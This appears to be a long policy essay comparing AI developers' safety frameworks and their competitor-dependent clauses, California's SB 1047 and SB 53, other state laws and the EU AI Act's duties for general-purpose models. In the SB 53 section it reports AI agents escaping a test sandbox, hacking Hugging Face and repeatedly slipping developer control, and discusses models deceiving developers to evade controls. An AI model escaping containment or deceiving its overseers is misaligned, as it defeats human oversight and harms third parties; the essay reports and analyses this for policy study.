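For two of the four thresholds in the policy, the division changes little. Anthropic expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendations on basic chemical and biological weapons, and on sabotage by AI systems, although it does not guarantee it. The columns come apart for more advanced weapons and for AI that can automate research. At the research threshold, the company plan is a programme of work:

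- start ambitious research projects on security;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or by models;
- assess its models' alignment systematically;
- become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders in its rewards programme combined;
- publish reports on all this, with review by at least one outside expert.

Under the industry-wide column, a developer should be able to argue strongly that no user, even one backed by a major state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the developer's models. The argument must also cover malicious insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and the possibility that the models have dangerous goals. Anthropic thinks this would probably require RAND's fourth security level, which aims to withstand theft by states. A company can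 complete every item in the first column and still be unable to make this argument.

Coordination could also make the measures in the second column cheaper. Anthropic notes that developers under a credible industry-wide regime would not need to treat each other as threats to their model weights, and would have to defend themselves only against those outside the regime. As more developers join, a technique that depends on coordination can therefore cost less to use, in addition to the benefit of not losing customers to the developers who join.

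### Three promises about competitors

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic set out commitments that depend on what competitors do, rather than simply dropping the demanding safeguards. These commitments apply in three situations, two of which involve "highly capable" models, meaning models that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It then promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, so Anthropic gives up at most its lead by keeping it. If Anthropic is four months ahead and the safeguards take ten months, it can wait until its rivals are close and then proceed without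 the safeguards.

In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. Anthropic then promises to match or exceed their overall protection, and to delay until it does. This promise could be much more burdensome because it has no time limit, but it no longer applies if even one competitor near the frontier is careless.

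The third covers a case where one competitor has a single better safeguard. If Anthropic could adopt the measure at similar or lower cost, it promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay anything. This spreads cost-competitive techniques from one company to another, but not expensive ones.

The most likely situation may be one that none of these clauses covers. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Anthropic has not promised any delay when rivals are that close and at least one of them cannot make a strong safety argument. Version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances, and by version 3.4 the policy said that it would "strongly consider"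 doing so. Anthropic was already free to pause if it wanted to, and it can comply with the new wording by considering a pause and deciding against it.

### The arguments over version 3.0

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a long blog post. According to Williams and Freund, he acknowledges that the biggest change was moving away from an implied promise to pause alone whenever that was necessary to keep risks low. He stresses how much effort even ASL-3 took to develop and implement, argues that the highest security standards are not currently possible, and does not expect sufficient regulation. If all this is right, the old policy would eventually have forced Anthropic to stop indefinitely, find a way to declare that its models were not dangerous enough to require those standards, or use the policy's exception.

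Williams and Freund reacted rather negatively to the document at first but became more favourable as they studied it. They argue that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, including ASL-3, and weakened only its promises about future ones. They also argue that the competitor clause already made the old promises conditional, and that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it will not follow in practice.

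Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company lower them if a rival was careless. The new policy starts with looser safeguards, which Anthropic promises to raise if its rivals raise theirs or if it has a clear lead. This changes what evidence is needed. Anthropic used to need evidence that a rival was careless before it could relax its safeguards. Now, unless it has a clear lead, it has to tighten them only if there is evidence that every relevant rival is careful. That evidence will often be poor, and the safeguards will then stay loose.

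They also worry about losing the credible signal a pause would have sent that Anthropic considered the danger serious, which might have led governments or other companies to act. A report that concludes the risk is too high but justifies releasing the model anyway would attract far less attention. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, which softens the criticism. They also think the company could have promised more without waiting for anyone and without much burden, for instance a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability.

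Some critics think Anthropic broke its word. Williams and Freund report complaints that the company let people believe the pause was binding and never corrected them. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, listed version 3.0 among Anthropic's failings because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had lost the company money or time, including delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, who writes about the industry, accepts that the losses were substantial.

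That reply shows a company willing to make sacrifices, but Calvin's complaint was about a promise. Rivals can't rely on sacrifices that a company chooses as it goes along, since it may choose differently next time. The record is mixed on the narrower charge that Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic never released a model in violation of the old policy's pause, because it first changed the policy openly and published an explanation. Anthropic also had an exception that would have let it proceed. But the point of promising safeguards in advance is to bind a company once they become inconvenient, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that time approached.

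### What other developers promised

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or revised their frameworks in 2025. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 kept strict default requirements, like Anthropic's old policy, but OpenAI may adjust them if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, publicly announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

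The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework anticipated the division Anthropic later made. Google DeepMind wrote that some safeguards do much less good unless the whole industry applies them, and that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. Meta said it would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack, a threshold that might not apply if a similar model were already on the market. xAI relied mainly on limits on test scores, such as a maximum rate at which a model may answer restricted questions about biology.

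| Policy | What the company promises alone | What depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (May 2025) | Required safeguards, or a pause | It may lower safeguards if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | ASL-3 protections, regular risk reports and work towards published goals | It will delay for a strong safety argument only if it has a clear lead or its relevant rivals can all make one |
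| OpenAI (April 2025) | Safeguards before releasing a model with high-risk capabilities, and during development at the critical level | It may lower safeguards, within limits, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Tests for critical capabilities and a plan for responding to them | Its adoption of some safeguards may depend on other developers adopting similar ones |
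| Meta (February 2025) | No release at high risk, and no further development at critical risk | A rival's equally capable model may keep Meta's below the critical threshold |
| xAI (August 2025) | Limits on scores in chosen safety tests | The score limits do not vary with rivals' conduct |

OpenAI's clause shows that Anthropic had an option beyond those its defenders describe. It could have kept the strict default and made the exception harder to use quietly by requiring a public announcement and stronger protections than the careless rival's. This would have addressed the fear of losing ground to competitors, the reason Anthropic put first, but not the problem of safeguards that nobody knows how to build.

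The clauses could also interact badly. If a rival releases a dangerous model with weak safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, and Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors no longer applies. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, but possibly only slightly. Williams and Freund feared a slower version of the same process, in which companies that had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken them without adding anything in return.

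### The research threshold in November 2026

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy four times between April and July 2026. Some changes strengthened oversight by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that shares in governing the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers. But *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) entitled at least 200 employees, rather than all regular-clearance staff as before, to a fully unredacted report, because some of the information had become too sensitive.

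The most important revisions concerned the threshold for automating AI research. In February, Anthropic had set it at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, a model would meet the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI could plausibly be responsible for much of a doubling in the pace of progress. If a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI ninefold, through threefold gains in both computing power and algorithms, a year at double pace would multiply it by about 81 (9 × 9).

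The July version also excluded the case where progress would have fallen to half its usual rate without AI's help and AI only restores it to normal. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what would have happened, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed because the overall trend has not accelerated. Anthropic argued that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had been difficult to define.

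The definition mattered because the numbers were close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

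On 10 November, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Mythos 5.2, which stated with some uncertainty that the model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the safety document covers only that model, while the prospectus refers to the direction of the company's research.

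The declaration counts in Anthropic's favour. A company that wanted to avoid its obligations could have waited for clearer data, which usually arrives after the acceleration has happened. But the obligations were also much lighter under version 3.4 than under the old policy, which would have called for safeguards beyond ASL-3 in response to such dramatic acceleration, and a pause if they were missing. Version 3.4 called for the programme of work in the company column, some of which Anthropic had already finished. It had launched the security projects by April. In October it announced that its automated search for jailbreaks had reached its target level nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

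The threshold also corresponds to the "highly capable" models in the competitor appendix, so this was the first time those promises could plausibly have applied. It is unclear whether they did, because the appendix covers only models that Anthropic has built or will build imminently, and Anthropic has not said which future models it meant or when it expects them. Zinner reports that the company was still "evaluating the implications". On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, but the declaration had not prompted this. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's blog post, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus of 26 October, about two weeks before it declared the threshold met. Anthropic chose the delay voluntarily and did not make it depend on rivals,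 which was more than the policy's company column required.

### Failed coordination or an offer to coordinate

These clauses can be read as a record of failure. Anthropic had hoped that a strict policy would start what Amodei calls a "race to the top". Other companies copied the format, but they adopted the less demanding parts more readily than the promise to stop. Anthropic then concluded that it could not carry out the most demanding parts alone. It warned investors in its prospectus that its models might improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does.

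Sceptics add that making a safety commitment conditional can be a way to avoid ever acting on it. Tech Trenches described an earlier Anthropic proposal, to slow down if every rival did the same, as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one of the rivals will never slow down.

That conclusion doesn't follow, as the game between two developers from the first section shows. Suppose each developer can either neglect safety or make a binding promise to take safety measures if the other makes the same promise. If both promise, both take the measures, and each ends at −3. If only one promises, neither takes them, and each ends at −8, the same as if nobody had promised. A developer therefore loses nothing by making the conditional promise and may gain 5, whereas an unconditional promise could leave it at −12. A company that sincerely wants everyone to be careful, but fears being the only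 one, would therefore write clauses much like those in these frameworks.

But the promises in the game are binding, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and the others can rewrite theirs whenever they like. Both players also know whether the condition holds. Outside the game, nobody has agreed on what counts as a strong argument that the risk is contained, and each company decides for itself whether its rivals have made one.

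A condition that all competitors meet a standard also becomes harder to satisfy as the number of competitors grows. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic has five relevant competitors and each independently has an 80% chance of meeting the standard. All five would meet it only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Even at 95% each, the condition would fail almost a quarter of the time. A condition that covered only the three or four largest developers would be easier to meet, but it might leave out a competitor that matters.

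How well such offers fit together also depends on where the companies start. If two companies begin with strict safeguards and each relaxes only if the other does, both can stay safe indefinitely. But if they begin with loose safeguards and each waits for strong evidence that the other has tightened, they may never tighten, even if both would gladly follow. By that standard, Anthropic's old clause was the better offer, and OpenAI's April 2025 clause was better than the one that replaced it.

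On balance, the clauses are weak evidence that coordination has failed. Anthropic changed course before any rival had put it in the position it feared, and no group of developers had yet tried to bind itself to a common standard for highly capable models. The clauses are better evidence that frontier developers will not promise in advance to bear a large, open-ended burden alone, though they sometimes bear a limited one. For the clauses to become an agreement, someone other than the companies would have to decide when the conditions hold. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in version 3.0, where it wrote that third parties, probably including national regulators, should determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are good enough.

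## California's SB 1047, SB 53 and the state laws that followed

In 2024, two years before Anthropic called for outside judges of safety, California's legislature passed a bill that would have given that job to the state's attorney general and courts. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, would have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which makes developers publish and follow safety frameworks but lets each company set its own requirements. Most of the leading American developers are based in California, so the two bills are good evidence of how large a safety cost a government was willing to impose on all of them at once.

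### What SB 1047 would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed by both houses, covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. A company that spent over $10 million fine-tuning (further training) such a model could also count as a developer. The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", including mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These harms also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little supervision in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

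Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, build in a way to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol clear enough for an outsider to check. Before releasing the model, or using it for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause a critical harm and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. Each year from 2026 it would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and a senior executive would have had to sign a statement of compliance. Developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

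Most of these requirements would have taken staff time and money. The provision most likely to delay a model banned its release or commercial use if it posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. A developer that could not fix the problem would have had to withhold the model indefinitely, regardless of what its rivals did. The duties before training could also have delayed a project, since a company with inadequate security could not lawfully have started. The shutdown requirement was probably less of a burden because each developer would have chosen the conditions for using it. An annual audit would rarely have interrupted a launch, but a bad result could have given the attorney general grounds to ask a court to stop the company.

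The bill left courts to work out what reasonable care meant. Among other factors, they could consider whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of developers with comparably powerful models. The standard therefore depended partly on competitors, as Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks later did, but a court, not the company, would have made the comparison. One careful developer could have raised the standard for everybody, because rivals with weaker protocols would have looked negligent. But if all the leading developers had weakened their protocols together, each could have cited the others in its defence.

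SB 1047 would have allowed fines for violations that caused injury, property damage or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, and 30% for later ones. That meant $10 million and then $30 million for the cheapest covered model, and $100 million and then $300 million for a model that took $1 billion of computing power. The attorney general could also have sued for damages. For a violation that neither caused harm nor imminently threatened it, the main remedy would have been a court order, which might have cost a company more than the fine if it kept a valuable model off the market.

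### The fight over the bill

Wiener weakened the bill in August 2024, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. He dropped a proposed new regulator, keeping only a nine-member board, and limited the fines to cases of harm or imminent danger. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though it was not certain. Elon Musk and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill.

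OpenAI opposed SB 1047, according to Gluck (2024) in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*. In a letter to Wiener, the company argued that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of the state, and that frontier risks called for federal rules. Google and Meta also opposed it. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* lists the Chamber of Commerce among several organisations that urged a veto. The bill still passed by 48 votes to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate, according to the Wikipedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

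Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not anyone was using it in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and thought a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

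Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations, as TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports. He complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. In *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two other groups that backed the bill called the veto a setback for responsible AI development around the world.

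The law Newsom signed a year later casts some doubt on his first objection. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with large revenues, so it does little about dangerous small models. It also ignores the setting in which a model is used. The main difference is that SB 53 demands less. In fairness to Newsom, a badly drawn threshold does less damage when it triggers only a duty to publish, and SB 53 requires a state department to review the threshold every year.

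### From the expert report to SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics, including the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, to recommend an approach. Their final report appeared in June 2025. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, it put strong emphasis on transparency and reporting, and Wiener rewrote SB 53 the following month to include its findings. The bill then went through a last round of amendments, which California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025) lists. Among other changes, the September amendments:

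- removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- raised the revenue at which the heaviest duties apply from $100 million to $500 million a year;
- limited several kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

Anthropic supported the amended SB 53. It wrote to the legislature that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed, and it preferred them to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also warned that without the law, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. By this account, SB 53 hardly raised safety costs for careful developers, and it helped them by preventing rivals from saving money by disclosing less.

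The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it further. They thought a fine of up to $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct a breach. They also objected to the revenue threshold, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small developers can build powerful models. The expert report had warned against such thresholds for the same reason. It had also endorsed "trust but verify", but without the audits, SB 53 gave the state few ways to check what developers reported.

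Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes him calling the new law a blueprint for other states, and reports that supporters considered it a first step. Two of the groups that had backed SB 1047, Encode and Economic Security California Action, also sponsored SB 53, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

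### SB 53's duties and what the legislature gave up

The statute, which GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reproduces, applies most fully to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must:

- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it;
- publish a transparency report by the time they release a new model, with summaries of their risk assessments and of outside evaluators' involvement;
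- send the state summaries of any assessments of the risk from models they use internally;
- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury;
- give staff who work on these risks an anonymous way to report concerns.

Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold publish a shorter report and must also report incidents. Frontier developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers face fines of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

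| Provision | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Over 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million | Changed |
| Release at unreasonable risk | Illegal | No ban | Dropped |
| Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Required | No such duty | Dropped |
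| Ability to shut a model down | Required before training | No such duty | Dropped |
| Safety policy | Had to satisfy the duty of reasonable care | Has to describe the company's own approach | Softened |
| Duty to follow the policy | Yes | Yes | Kept |
| Public reports | Redacted safety protocol and audit report | Framework, plus a report with each new model | Kept in a different form |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Dropped |
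| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, including some failures of control | Usually within 15 days, and mostly after actual harm | Softened |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and unpaid safety advisers | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Softened |
| Checks on customers renting enough computing power to train a covered model | Required of data-centre operators | None | Dropped |
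| Penalties | Up to 30% of training cost, plus damages and court orders | Up to $1 million per violation | Softened |

All the provisions that could have forced a developer to withhold a model disappeared. A transparency report might delay a launch for as long as it takes to write. Requiring one would still have been useful for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released before publishing its model card.

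A company could still have to delay a release if its own framework requires it. Breaking a promise in a framework used to damage only a company's reputation, but under SB 53 the attorney general can sue. However, the law lets a company change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. In February 2026, two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and publicly explained why. A developer can therefore avoid the law's penalties by openly withdrawing a promise instead of quietly ignoring it. SB 53 also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague or modest framework is harder to break.

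### Alleged breaches and a lawsuit

The first accusation came within six weeks, in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI was treating the model as high-risk in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definite proof that it had reached that threshold. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards to stop such models from deceiving their developers or sabotaging safety research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of these safeguards. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that could also work alone for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous.

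The case shows that a company that drafts its own rule may be able to find a reading under which it complied, and the attorney general would have to persuade a court otherwise. The Midas Project's second complaint, in September, would be easier to check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports the group's claim that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. By early December the attorney general had not announced a penalty over either complaint.

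SB 53 was also little use in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI had no duty to report the attack because the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The statute's wording is slightly more open to argument, because it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls. It exempts tests designed to elicit that behaviour, but OpenAI was testing hacking ability, so the exemption may not apply. The state would still have to show that the models deceived OpenAI and that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

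SB 1047 would have come closer to covering the attack. It defined incidents to include a model acting on its own in a way no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical controls, if either demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. A developer would have had 72 hours to report an incident. The bill's ban on release would not have helped, because it exempted training and reasonable evaluation.

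California acted against OpenAI anyway. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then demanded documents (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, broke its own internal policies and ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

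The suit's two claims rest on California's Unfair Competition Law and its law of public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and court orders. A court order could make OpenAI change how it trains and tests models, while SB 53 provides only for fines. If Bonta wins, these older laws will have imposed a larger safety cost on a frontier developer than SB 53, which California wrote to regulate such developers. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

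### New York, Illinois and California's second round

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Much like SB 1047, the bill would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Fines could have reached $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the ban, brought the text close to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

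The final version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, still goes further than California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Its specialist staff may notice breaches that a busy attorney general would miss, which raises the expected penalty. But the law adds only disclosure duties and some administrative costs, so it is unlikely to change a developer's decision about releasing a model.

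Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, two years before the audits California removed from SB 53 would have started. An audit costs more than a published report, and a developer that expects an audit has a reason to keep its promises in the meantime. However, an auditor who visits once a year will usually examine a model after its release. An audit requirement alone does not block a release, though a bad result could influence the next one if it exposed the company to a lawsuit or a court order.

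California returned to outside checking in September 2026 with SB 813 and AB 1405. As drafted in 2025, SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify that a developer met safety standards, in return for some protection in court. AB 1405 would have created a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. Under those drafts, a developer would seek certification only if it thought the legal protection was worth what certification required, and the register would mainly burden auditors. Neither draft would force a company to withhold a model, although a developer might fix a problem before release to qualify for the protection.

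Newsom also signed an executive order that month calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. SB 1047, which he had vetoed two years earlier, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down.

### Whether disclosure leads to costlier duties

These events could be read as evidence that costly duties cannot pass. California and New York both removed a ban on unreasonably risky releases before enacting their laws. California also dropped its audit requirement and cut the maximum fine by 90%, and a more modest bill failed in Utah.

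But both legislatures passed the ban, California's by large margins. The obstacle in each state was the governor, who could block the bill or insist on changes. This matters for forecasting because a single official can change position after a serious accident, or lose office. Some legislators may also have voted for the ban because they expected the governor to soften it, in which case it had fewer real supporters than votes.

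On the more hopeful reading, disclosure is the first step towards costlier duties. SB 53 states that "additional legislation may be needed" if smaller developers' models become dangerous, and lawmakers in Illinois and California have since turned to audits. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. That motive would not make the rules less useful, since coordination works best when the companies it binds want it, but it would give OpenAI a reason to favour duties that burden smaller rivals most.

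The sequence of events is only partial evidence that the disclosure law caused this. The public learned of the attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI, not from a report that SB 53 required, and the attack did more than the law to change the politics. Disclosure did help outsiders hold a company to its public commitments. The Midas Project could compare OpenAI's conduct with its published framework, and Bonta's suit relies partly on the company's public assurances about safety.

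State laws since SB 53 have expanded the checking of companies' promises, which makes breaches easier to detect, but no state has restored the power to stop an unreasonably risky release. Better checking adds little burden for companies that already keep their promises, and the burden on other companies depends on how much they promised. These laws therefore offer weak support for techniques that depend on coordination. They offer more support for less burdensome techniques that companies are willing to write into their frameworks, provided that neither Congress nor the president displaces the state laws first.

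## The EU's duties for general-purpose models and the simplification drive

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, a power that the American state legislatures gave up. General-purpose models can do many different tasks, and they include the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. The law covers any company that sells such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. However, the Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2026, and by then European governments and companies had spent two years arguing that the EU regulated too much.

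### What the Act requires

The provider of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops it and puts it on the market, has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build products on it, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the content it used for training. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two. These duties take staff time, and the summary may lead copyright holders to sue, but none of them would make a model less capable or delay it for long.

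The more expensive duties apply only to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones. Open-source developers get no exemption here. The provider of such a model must also:

- evaluate it, including through red-teaming;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society in the EU;
- report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
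- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. This is a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 1047 and SB 53. The Act has no revenue threshold, so a small company with a powerful model has the same duties as a large one. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is unusually harmless for its size, but the Commission may disagree. The Commission can also add a smaller model to the category because of its abilities or its number of users.

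The duties apply to any developer that offers a model to European customers, so one in San Francisco or Hangzhou has to meet the same requirements as Mistral in Paris. It must also appoint a representative in the EU. Within its own market, Europe therefore largely avoids the problem of rules that burden only domestic companies. A developer that still sells to European customers cannot escape the rules by moving its offices.

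A developer could still leave the EU market or release its models elsewhere first. If it earned a fifth of its profit in the EU, it would rather withdraw than accept a safety measure that cost more than a fifth of its worldwide profit. Meta withheld some of its models from the EU in 2024, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, although its dispute with regulators then was mainly about privacy. But a company can't confine every safety measure to Europe. It has one set of model weights to protect and usually tests a model once for all its markets, so any security or testing it improves in order to sell in Europe also benefits people elsewhere.

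These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were already on sale into line.

### How the Code of Practice turns duties into steps

The Act requires a company to mitigate systemic risks, but it doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much. After consulting companies, researchers and campaigners, independent experts filled in these details in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025.

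The Code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while other companies must do so another way. The Commission has also promised signatories "increased trust" and will focus on whether they follow the Code, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*.

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all providers of general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models carry systemic risk. It asks them to:

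1. write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office;
2. identify the model's risks, always considering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation;
3. test the model for those risks, usually with independent outside evaluators as well as their own staff;
4. decide whether the risks are acceptable;
5. put safeguards and security in place;
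6. report to the AI Office on the model and its risks when they release it;
7. monitor the model after release and report serious incidents.

Most of this resembles what leading developers had already promised at Seoul or in their own policies. Outside testing is more of a burden, because the evaluators need time with a finished or nearly finished model. The chapter suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations, whereas OpenAI had completed its internal testing of GPT-4o in a week.

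By the start of August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the Code, along with some smaller companies. Meta refused. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter. It called the copyright provisions an overreach and said other parts would seriously harm innovation. No Chinese developer was on the Commission's first list of signatories.

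Meta still has to obey the Act, and the Commission warned that companies that had not signed the Code might receive more requests for information. The Code therefore differs from the White House commitments, which imposed no obligations on companies that did not sign.

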